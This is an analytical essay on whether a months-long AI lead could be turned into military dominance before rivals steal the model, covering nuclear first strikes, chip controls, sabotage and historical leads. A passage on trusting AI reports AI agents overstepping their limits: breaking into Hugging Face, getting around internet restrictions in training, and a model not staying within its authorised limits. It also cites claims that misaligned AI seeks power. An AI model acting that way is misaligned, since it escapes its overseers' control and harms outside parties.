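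*The Oracle's Gambit* applies more widely where one side has to complete a slow step that AI cannot speed up. Weapons production may be one. If the leader starts building a new weapon six months before its rival steals the design, the rival may still be six months behind in production. But the leader keeps that head start only if it has the factories to use it. A rival that can build the same weapon three times as fast would have as many weapons as the leader three months after starting production.

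## Turning an AI lead into military power

How long a leader needs to turn an AI model into military power depends largely on how much it has to build. Routes that need little beyond software could take months, while those that need factories would probably take years. Even a quick route may fail against a rival with nuclear weapons, because the leader would have to be nearly certain of stopping every weapon the rival could use to retaliate.

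### From a model to a usable advantage

Suppose a leader wants to use a new model against a rival's nuclear missiles. It could have the model search the satellite images and intercepted signals the leader already collects for signs of missile launchers. Or it could have the model design a network of satellites and missile interceptors, and then build the network. The times in the table are invented and fairly optimistic.

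| Step | Searching existing data | Building satellites and interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 month | 6 months |
| Testing | 2 months | 12 months |
| Production | None | 24 months |
| Integration with existing forces | 2 months | 6 months |
| Training | 1 month | 3 months |
| Political decision | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 7 months | 52 months |

Design is probably the step that AI can speed up most. If it took no time, the totals would still be 6 months for the search and 46 for the network. Halving the time for testing and integration as well would reduce them to 4 and 37 months. A leader that expects a theft after six months could then finish the search but not the network, which would take 13 months even with instant production. Overlapping some of the steps would shorten both routes, though people can't train on equipment before it exists.

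*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will speed up research unevenly, most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where reasoning and simulation are enough, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Missile flight tests are both slow and expensive, which suggests that AI would speed up missile development less than research in those fields.

Some preparations are also easier for a rival to see than others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy points out that nobody outside might notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing data it already had. Other countries would notice if it filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile defence system, and they would have time to respond. Improving software is therefore both faster and harder to counter than building new hardware.

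### Why armed forces absorb technology slowly

History suggests that the integration step takes far longer than the two to six months in the table. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, study how general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, change warfare. These technologies have many uses, keep improving, and bring most of their benefits only after people redesign other things around them. Factories got their first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their plants.

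The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Senior officers resisted because radio let people on land give orders to captains who had run their ships independently. Submarines spread somewhat faster because they had a narrower purpose and required less reorganisation. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

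Even if everything had happened ten times as fast, radio would have taken eighteen months and submarines nearly sixteen months, and better research would not have changed the minds of the Navy's senior officers ten times as fast.

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and suggest that, if it follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. This forecast rests on one historical case, and they mention evidence that countries now adopt such technologies faster. People also had to redesign factories to use electricity, whereas AI may do some of the reorganising itself. Their theory is a good argument against general military superiority within months. It applies less to a single use of AI, such as finding missile launchers, which is more like the submarine than electricity.

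They also argue that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic jamming in combat in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies. When it fought Germany at Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. Russia stayed much closer to Britain in submarines, which depended less on a broad industry. By the same reasoning, a country that steals a model gains little military power from it without engineers who can adapt it to hundreds of uses. This probably protects the United States against many countries that might steal a model, but much less against China, which has a large AI industry.

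### What a disarming strike would require

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, see nuclear deterrence as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and answer with a devastating one. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could take that ability away from a rival: destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the rival launches.

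Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them. But the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface.

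Even excellent analysis cannot reveal a submarine that no sensor has picked up, so this route probably requires hardware too. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of radar satellites, which can detect wakes in some conditions, and laser satellites, which can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Pimpale adds that only underwater drones could follow the submarines continuously. Winter-Levy expects covering even part of the ocean to take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot stay at sea for long. A rival could also jam the sensors or broadcast recordings of submarines to create false targets.

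AI could help more with finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles. The United States probably already has more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could use them to narrow the search. Most public studies assume that the attacker would then bombard the remaining area with nuclear warheads. If a truck could be anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres and each warhead covered 50, destroying it would take at least 20 warheads. Narrowing the area to 100 square kilometres would reduce that minimum to two. But the defender can respond without advanced AI. It can enlarge the area again by driving the trucks faster, and it can build decoys or hang netting over roads.

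Cyberattacks on a rival's command network are perhaps the most plausible software route, but the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. An attack might delay a response without preventing it. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

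Missile defence would have to stop any weapons that escaped. A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in under 30 minutes. It can also release decoys that cost much less than the interceptors sent after them. AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but it would need data that rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. A country could also avoid the defences by using a nuclear torpedo or smuggling a bomb across a border.

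### Three hundred warheads

A leader might develop some of these abilities and still not dare to use them. Suppose its rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one, whether on the ground or in flight. On average, three get through. If each success is independent of the others, the chance that none gets through is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The next table shows how reliable the attack would have to be.

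| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Combining methods greatly improves the chance of stopping every warhead. If a first strike destroys 99% of the warheads and missile defence stops 90% of the rest, the chance of stopping each one rises to 99.9%, and the chance that none gets through rises from 5% to 74%. If the rival aims at cities, the leader still has about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one.

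Many real warheads share a launcher, so their chances of survival are not independent. If the 300 warheads are on 30 launchers, each carrying ten, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is 74%, compared with 5% if the warheads were independent. The average number of surviving warheads is still three, because failures are rarer but each leaves at least ten. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200.

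A hidden flaw could also affect every part of the attack at once. If there is a 10% chance that the rival has fooled the whole tracking system, the chance of success cannot exceed 90%, however accurate the system seems. The leader can test its methods on models of the rival's forces, but not on the real submarines and command networks together, because a full rehearsal would look like the start of a war. For this reason, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a leader could ever be confident enough to attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons, and launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that basis. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

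The leading country may not need a perfect strike. The 80,000 Hours interviewer imagines an attack that destroys 295 of 300 weapons, and thinks a country might see five nuclear explosions as very different from 300. American policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way, but most academic specialists think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. Rodriguez sides with the specialists in a summary of the interview, saying that even a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. The specialists are probably right about a country considering an unprovoked attack, since the 15 warheads that survived such a strike could kill millions of its people. A government that already expected a nuclear war might decide differently.

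Partial success in tracking missile submarines could also endanger the leader. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate a state's submarines reliably could make that state less confident that it can retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) adds that such a state might feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses them. The leader would then be more likely to suffer a nuclear attack and still be unable to prevent one.

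### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented disarming strikes so far. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can never afford enough interceptors. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, an interceptor then costs $100,000 and a missile still costs $1 million, so building more interceptors becomes worthwhile.

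The example cuts the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction, which is more than the forecast supports. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and cheap decoys would still favour the side firing missiles. Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend between 49% and 69% of their budgets on research and administration. If AI did all of that for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest would have to come from production, which includes some office work but also welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale argues that many components are expensive mainly because of the design and testing behind them. For example, a device that helps a satellite determine its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few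 thousand.

The leader's cost advantage also depends on the rival not having the same AI. If the rival stole the model and cut the cost of its missiles by the same factor, interceptors would again cost ten times as much as missiles. Pimpale's route therefore requires an AI lead that lasts the years it takes to design and build several enormous projects. He expects a lagging rival to respond by building more weapons, sabotaging the leader's AI or seeking a treaty, but stealing the model might be cheaper than any of these.

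### Weapons nobody has thought of

These obstacles all concern known weapons and defences, but very fast research might produce something that makes the obstacles irrelevant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In the paper's illustration, if the years from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into ten, the Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926 and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. Few people in 1925 could have listed the atomic bomb among the threats to prepare for, and a similar surprise could now appear in the time it takes a rival to steal the model.

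Like Kokotajlo's argument, the comparison assumes that everything speeds up equally, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself does not expect. The paper suggests imagining people coping with the same technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum during the Cuban missile crisis. A leader could act that fast only by deciding in advance or by leaving more of the decision to AI.

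Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusions. According to Winter-Levy, the question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. If it does, the leader may briefly have a chance to strike. Nobody can estimate how long it would take to develop a weapon that nobody has imagined, so a short lead isn't obviously safe for everyone else. But the leader would still have to build the weapon and know that it worked before using it against a nuclear power.

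### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without aggression towards other countries, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by growing so much faster than they do that it dominates the world economy. Countries that all grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, a country that started earlier pulls further ahead. Forethought thinks such a country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

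A six-month lead would matter this much only if growth became extraordinarily fast. If two economies follow the same path six months apart, the leading economy is only 1.5% larger at 3% annual growth, 41% larger if output doubles every year, and 64 times as large if output doubles every month. For the leader to produce 99% of their combined output, output would have to double about every four weeks. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that a head start of years in the intelligence explosion would be enough even for a small country, and that months might be, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

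Factories and robots take time to build, so turning an AI lead into military power seems much more likely to take years than months, as RAND's simulations also suggest. A rival that stole the weights would still need its own factories, but the weights could help it build them before the leader had finished building its own. Even if the leader became overwhelmingly wealthy, the rival would still have its nuclear weapons.

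### The time it takes to trust an AI

Turning an AI lead into military power also takes time because the leader must make sure that its AI does what it asks. The more than 60 specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026 thought testing was falling behind military use. They observed that policymakers often knew too little about the models to write precise rules, and that AI developers often knew too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis.

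OpenAI's difficulties in 2026 show how safety problems can take up time that a leader might need. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

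The company also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI could still use the model internally, so it did not necessarily lose its technical lead by cancelling the release. But a model that exceeds its authority in a company's tests is not ready to control weapons or attack another country's command network.

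A two-week pause uses up about a thirteenth of a six-month window, and a much longer one could use up all of it. During a pause, spies can keep working and rivals can keep training. It is unclear how much ground OpenAI lost, partly because other companies had safety problems too. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

A leader that skips these precautions might lose control of its AI, and any advantage with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that an AI with the wrong goals may seek power and resources because these are useful for almost any goal. Suppose a careful leader has a 40% chance of finishing before the theft and a 5% chance of losing control, while a hasty one has a 60% chance of finishing and a 40% chance of losing control. If the two risks are independent, the careful leader has a 38% chance of finishing in time and keeping control,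 compared with 36% for the hasty one. The hasty leader is also eight times as likely to lose control, which could be far worse than losing the race.

Supporters of racing answer that better models help researchers learn how to control AI, both as subjects to study and as research assistants. That may well be true, but researchers still need time with each new model before anyone relies on it. A thief that takes the model during that time won't know how to control it either, but may put it to military use first if it does less testing.

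## Using a short lead to shut off a rival's access

A leader that cannot make its lead decisive within six months might use those months to gain more time. It could secure its own systems before a theft, restrict the chips a thief would need, disable a rival's ability to run a stolen model, or negotiate an agreement while it is still ahead. Only better security is likely to help within months of starting. Chip controls take years to have their full effect, and an attack on a rival's data centres would need long preparation and could start a war. Talks between the United States and China have so far produced nothing that would protect a lead.

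### Finding the flaws first

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so selected organisations could fix their software before attackers had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measured the results.

Twelve organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic itself, had early access to the model, and IBM joined in May. Anthropic's terms excluded companies under Chinese or Russian control, and independent security researchers had no access either. In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations but did not name them.

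Mosk counted the flaws that became public in each firm's products from six months before the launch to six months after it, and compared the 13 named members with 267 Chinese firms. Using difference-in-differences, he attributed to the model only the growth in the members' disclosures beyond that of the Chinese firms. This works if disclosures in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no significant divergence before the members had access, and no effect when he repeated the test as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

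The members' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Mosk concludes that access roughly doubled the number of existing, unreported flaws that firms removed from their software. The rise began in March, only a few weeks after the first members started using the model, so a leader could get this benefit well within a six-month window.

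The size of the effect depends on which firms the members are compared with. The Chinese firms are much smaller, follow stricter national rules on disclosure, and include several makers of cheap routers. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the members' disclosures rose by only about 40%. However, Mosk ended that comparison in May, before most of the increase, because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

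More flaws were found, but the number of members' flaws that attackers exploited stayed about the same. Mosk notes that attackers had probably prepared many of these attacks before the launch. He also could not see how many flaws remained or whether users had installed the fixes.

Fixing flaws may now be slower than finding them. Mosk found that vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but he could measure this only for flaws that had become public. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. The 13 members together published about 470 more flaws a month than expected, and at that rate publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months.

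### Why safer software may not mean safer weights

AI companies run their models on cloud services and chips from several Glasswing members, so the repairs probably make weights somewhat harder to steal. But they would not stop an insider such as Linwei Ding, who took files from Google while working there, or an intruder with physical access to the machines. A hacker needs only one way in, so fixing half the flaws may reduce the risk of theft by much less than half.

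Suppose the average theft lag is six months, with half the risk coming from software flaws and half from insiders and physical access. If the repairs halve the software risk, the average lag rises to eight months. If they eliminate it, the lag rises to twelve. To gain more time than that, the leader has to guard against insiders and physical intruders, which takes longer than having a model check code for flaws. Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would need about a year to raise security by two of RAND's levels.

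Security can also come too late. Once a rival has the weights, better protection is useful only for the leader's next model.

### Restricting the chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and is still closing gaps in those restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

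A leader can cut off a rival's rented chips faster than the rest of its compute, because their owner can stop renting them out. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an IFP estimate that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, losing that quarter would slow Chinese research by 13%, or less than one month of lost progress over six months.

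Chips already in China keep working, so a ban on new ones takes effect gradually. Suppose China's compute would otherwise double every six months, the rate Gan assumes, and a ban stops that growth completely. Under the same square-root rule, China would still do 84% as much research in the first six months as it would have without the ban, but only 46% as much over two years.

No ban has been close to perfect. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that some smuggled shipments contain a handful of chips and others as many as 10,000, and that the American agency responsible for stopping them has very limited resources. Anthropic notes that prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A former OpenAI researcher claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax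 built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China.

Checking where chips are could make smuggling harder. In one method, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, but probably not those already smuggled into China.

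China would struggle to replace American chips quickly. Anthropic, which supports the controls, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A leader with a six-month window therefore benefits mainly from controls that governments introduced years earlier, and new ones add little in that time.

### What would make a stolen copy useless?

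Nobody can take back stolen weights. A two-terabyte model fits on one portable drive, and the thief can make any number of copies and keep them offline, out of hackers' reach. If the thief had ten copies and the leader had a 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten would be only 35%, and the thief could replace the others from a single survivor. The leader would also never know whether it had found every copy.

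However, the thief needs chips to run the model and cannot copy those. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a two-terabyte model takes at least 25 of them, and perhaps 40 to leave some memory for computation. Forty H100s draw about 28 kilowatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary commercial building. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and its cooling equipment and large power connection are hard to hide from satellites.

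The leader is therefore unlikely to be able to stop a thief from running the model. A thief that wants to study the model or use it for a few hacking operations could do so almost unhindered unless the leader denied it nearly every advanced chip in the country. Losing chips would do more damage to a large research programme. The table starts from the estimate that China has about one-sixteenth of America's AI compute and assumes that both countries use the same share for research. It uses the square-root rule to show how much more compute China would have to lose for its research to slow to a given fraction of America's pace.

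| China's research pace relative to America's | Compute it could keep, relative to America's | Further cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 6.25% | None |
| One fifth | 4% | 36% |
| One tenth | 1% | 84% |
| One twentieth | 0.25% | 96% |

Under the same rule, even destroying half of a rival's chips would leave its research 71% as fast as before.

Cuts as deep as those in the last two rows would probably require attacks on data centres. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks might be less dangerous, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that few have had a large effect, even in wars involving countries with strong hacking forces. Finding enough targets and preparing to disable them all at once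 would probably take years. The leader would also have to notice the theft, and the security specialists Dean polled thought the American government had only about an even chance of doing so within a month.

A temporary disruption could still help if it keeps the thief from making much use of the copy until the copy is out of date. If the leader is making AI progress at twice the earlier pace, delaying the thief by three months puts the copy another six months behind, measured at that earlier pace. This might be useful to a leader that is about to finish, but it would hardly justify an attack that could start a nuclear war.

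### The rival can threaten sabotage too

A follower may attack before the leader finishes, whether or not it has stolen anything. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this threat could stop any country from seeking dominance through AI. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seeks dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, using anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough.

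Sabotage is a further limit on the leader's window. If *S* is the time until sabotage stops the leader's project, the leader needs

*C* < min(*T*, *R*, *S*).

Sabotage can defeat the leader just by delaying it. A leader that needs five months to finish and expects its model to be stolen after six would normally finish in time, but if sabotage costs it three months, it finishes two months too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage could only slow AI progress, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed huge data centres. That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to prevent superintelligence permanently, but a follower that expects to steal the model or catch up soon may only need a short delay.

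The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference mathematically. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the rival, costs *I* to attempt, and brings damage *D* in retaliation if it fails. It is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 50% chance of working is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 102, and a strike with a 10% chance only if success is worth more than 910. An attack is therefore pointless against a rival that can almost certainly retaliate, and both sides can safely wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner gains complete dominance and the loser cannot retaliate, so waiting is dangerous. That conclusion depends on the assumption of complete dominance, which is doubtful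 while the loser still has nuclear weapons.

#### Knowing when to act

MAIM also requires each country to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the visible signs, such as chips and data centres, can mislead. A country might stockpile chips for ordinary cloud services, or make a breakthrough in algorithms that outsiders don't notice. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to detect and respond to, and research spread over many laboratories is hard to watch.

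Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a country is making a bid for dominance, and its rival's spies raise the alarm 90% of the time when there is a bid and 10% of the time when there isn't. Only about a third of their alarms would then be genuine. Waiting for stronger evidence would reduce mistaken attacks, but it would also leave the rival less time to stop a real bid.

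Better spying would help, but a spy who can see how well a model performs may also be able to steal its weights or the research behind it. A leader cannot easily tell whether a spy is there to observe or to steal, so it has good reason to shut out the observers that MAIM depends on.

Attribution is also difficult. When a training run fails, its owner may not know whether a foreign agent sabotaged it or an engineer made a mistake. Unrecognised sabotage can delay a project, but the leader will not take it as a warning to stop. The leader may also retaliate against the wrong country. *AI Security Priorities* says that any American policy for deterring attacks on AI companies would have to remain credible when the attacker's identity is in dispute.

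#### Escalation

Governments might begin with covert sabotage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think important projects could become very resistant to it, partly because AI would find and repair flaws. A missile strike might then be the only remaining threat. A government could strike the wrong data centre if its rival had hidden the real project elsewhere, and the conflict could become nuclear. Mazarr adds that a country may be able to prevent the attack if it reaches superintelligence first, which gives its rival a reason to strike early.

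Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised several of these objections soon after the proposal appeared. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers their complaint that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive. It argues that seeking total dominance is the real aggression, that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence, and that international norms will adapt. These arguments may justify the threat in principle, but a government acting in self-defence can still misjudge its rival's progress.

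Mazarr doubts that either country will face a single moment when it must attack or submit. He expects AI to advance in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. He recommends that countries defend, hide and disperse their AI infrastructure. Dispersal would make sabotage harder, but it could make theft easier if the leader keeps copies of its weights in more places.

### An agreement while ahead

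The leader could instead offer to limit its own AI in return for limits on its rival's. Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead. This is plausible, because a rival that expects to catch up soon has little reason to make concessions. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

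The prospect of theft weakens the leader's position further. If the chance of theft is constant and the average lag is six months, the rival has a 63% chance of getting the model within six months without conceding anything. The leader can still offer things the rival cannot steal, such as access to new chips or a promise not to attack. But the rival may reasonably doubt that promise if the leader instead uses its lead to try to cut the rival off.

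*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a larger lead could make foreign governments fear that the leader will use a decisive advantage to destroy their independence, and that they might accept the risk of nuclear war to prevent this. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States show restraint in using new capabilities. He accepts that promises alone won't work because neither side trusts the other enough.

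Negotiations have also been slow compared with a six-month window. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After six months, the talks had produced no limits on training, chips or the use of stolen models.

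Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to report to each other. McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

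A useful agreement would need limits that both sides can check. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that better monitoring supported nuclear treaties, through each country's own surveillance and joint verification. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but they could not prove that nobody had a stolen model on a drive hidden in a safe. Limits on large-scale computing would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on possessing stolen weights, and they would still restrict a thief that already had a copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would add penalties for cheating, perhaps severe economic sanctions, but they say few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to deter a country that expects a decisive advantage.

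## Short technological leads in history

States have often had an important weapon or machine months or years before their rivals. Of the seven leads examined most closely here, only one helped to decide a war outright, and in that case the loser had known about the weapon for years without adopting it. In most of the others, the rival caught up or found a defence before the leader had enough of the new weapon to win. This suggests that a short lead is hard to use, although no rival could copy any of these weapons as easily as a file, and none of them made research faster.

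### Which leads to count

In a discussion of Katja Grace's chapter summary, one reader cited the Spanish in sixteenth-century America as an example of a decisive lead, since a few hundred men conquered empires of millions. Others replied that disease killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish. The Spanish also had a technological lead of centuries, so their victories are weak evidence about a lead of six months.

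Technological leads that didn't prove decisive are easier to forget. Germany began using the V-2, the only long-range ballistic missile then in service, in September 1944 but surrendered eight months later. France developed an early machine gun before its war with Prussia in 1870, but kept it so secret that few French soldiers knew how to use it. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives the civilian example of Thomas Edison, who arguably won the race for electricity and became rich, but without changing the balance of power between countries.

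Forgetting the short leads that failed can make such leads seem decisive far more often than they were. Suppose that 10 of 100 short leads were decisive, and that people remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Nearly half of the leads they remember would then be decisive, compared with one in ten overall.

A fairer sample would choose technologies by how important they seemed at the time, whatever came of them. Bostrom's list of six Cold War races in *Superintelligence* comes close. The table gives the dates behind his intervals.

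| Technology | First | Second | Interval | Interval under another definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months | |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 36 months | 9 months, counting a weaker Soviet design |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | Under 1 month | 10 months, counting only flights into orbit |
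| Intercontinental missile, in service | US, September 1959 | USSR, January 1960 | 4 months | USSR first by 15 months, counting full-range test flights |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads, in service | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | About 5 years | |

Bostrom's dates are broadly right, but several intervals depend on what counts as having the technology. His table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but his 36-month interval runs to 1955. For intercontinental missiles, the definition also changes which country was ahead.

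None of these leads gave either superpower lasting dominance. But the list covers only two countries, both of which had the resources to follow the other, and it leaves out any race in which one side fell so far behind that it never finished.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and for the next four years no other country had one. That monopoly is probably the closest historical parallel to having an AI model that nobody else can match. Soviet spies stole the bomb's design almost as soon as it existed.

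#### What the spies took

In October 1941, Soviet intelligence received its first important document on the atomic bomb, a British report concluding that one was feasible. The historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that Moscow did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the Soviet project, saw the report about a year later and realised that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought.

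The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. He warned the Soviet Union of a problem with plutonium that its own scientists could not have discovered, because they had none to test. He also described the plutonium bomb in detail. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, he reported in September 1945 on the rate of American production, and Beria received a detailed plan of the bomb the next month.

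Fuchs was not the only Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* describes a Soviet military spy who may have contributed more than anyone except Fuchs. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the role of Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, remained hidden for 70 years, so a government can evidently go decades without learning who took its most important secrets.

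The first Soviet bomb followed the American design because Kurchatov and his chief designer thought copying was the fastest way to a working weapon. They still didn't test it until almost four years after Beria received the plan. Kokotajlo uses this delay as evidence that a leader can stay years ahead despite spies.

Most of the delay came from making the bomb material. Physics Today reports that in June 1941 the Soviet Union had no significant infrastructure for extracting uranium ore and had found no promising deposits. Soviet scientists sent to occupied Germany in May 1945 found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov reportedly thought had saved a year in building an experimental reactor. Even so, Holloway says the Soviet Union still did not know in August where the uranium for the whole project would come from. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half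 of them mining or looking for uranium. The project also had to shut down its first plutonium reactor for a year.

#### How much time the theft saved

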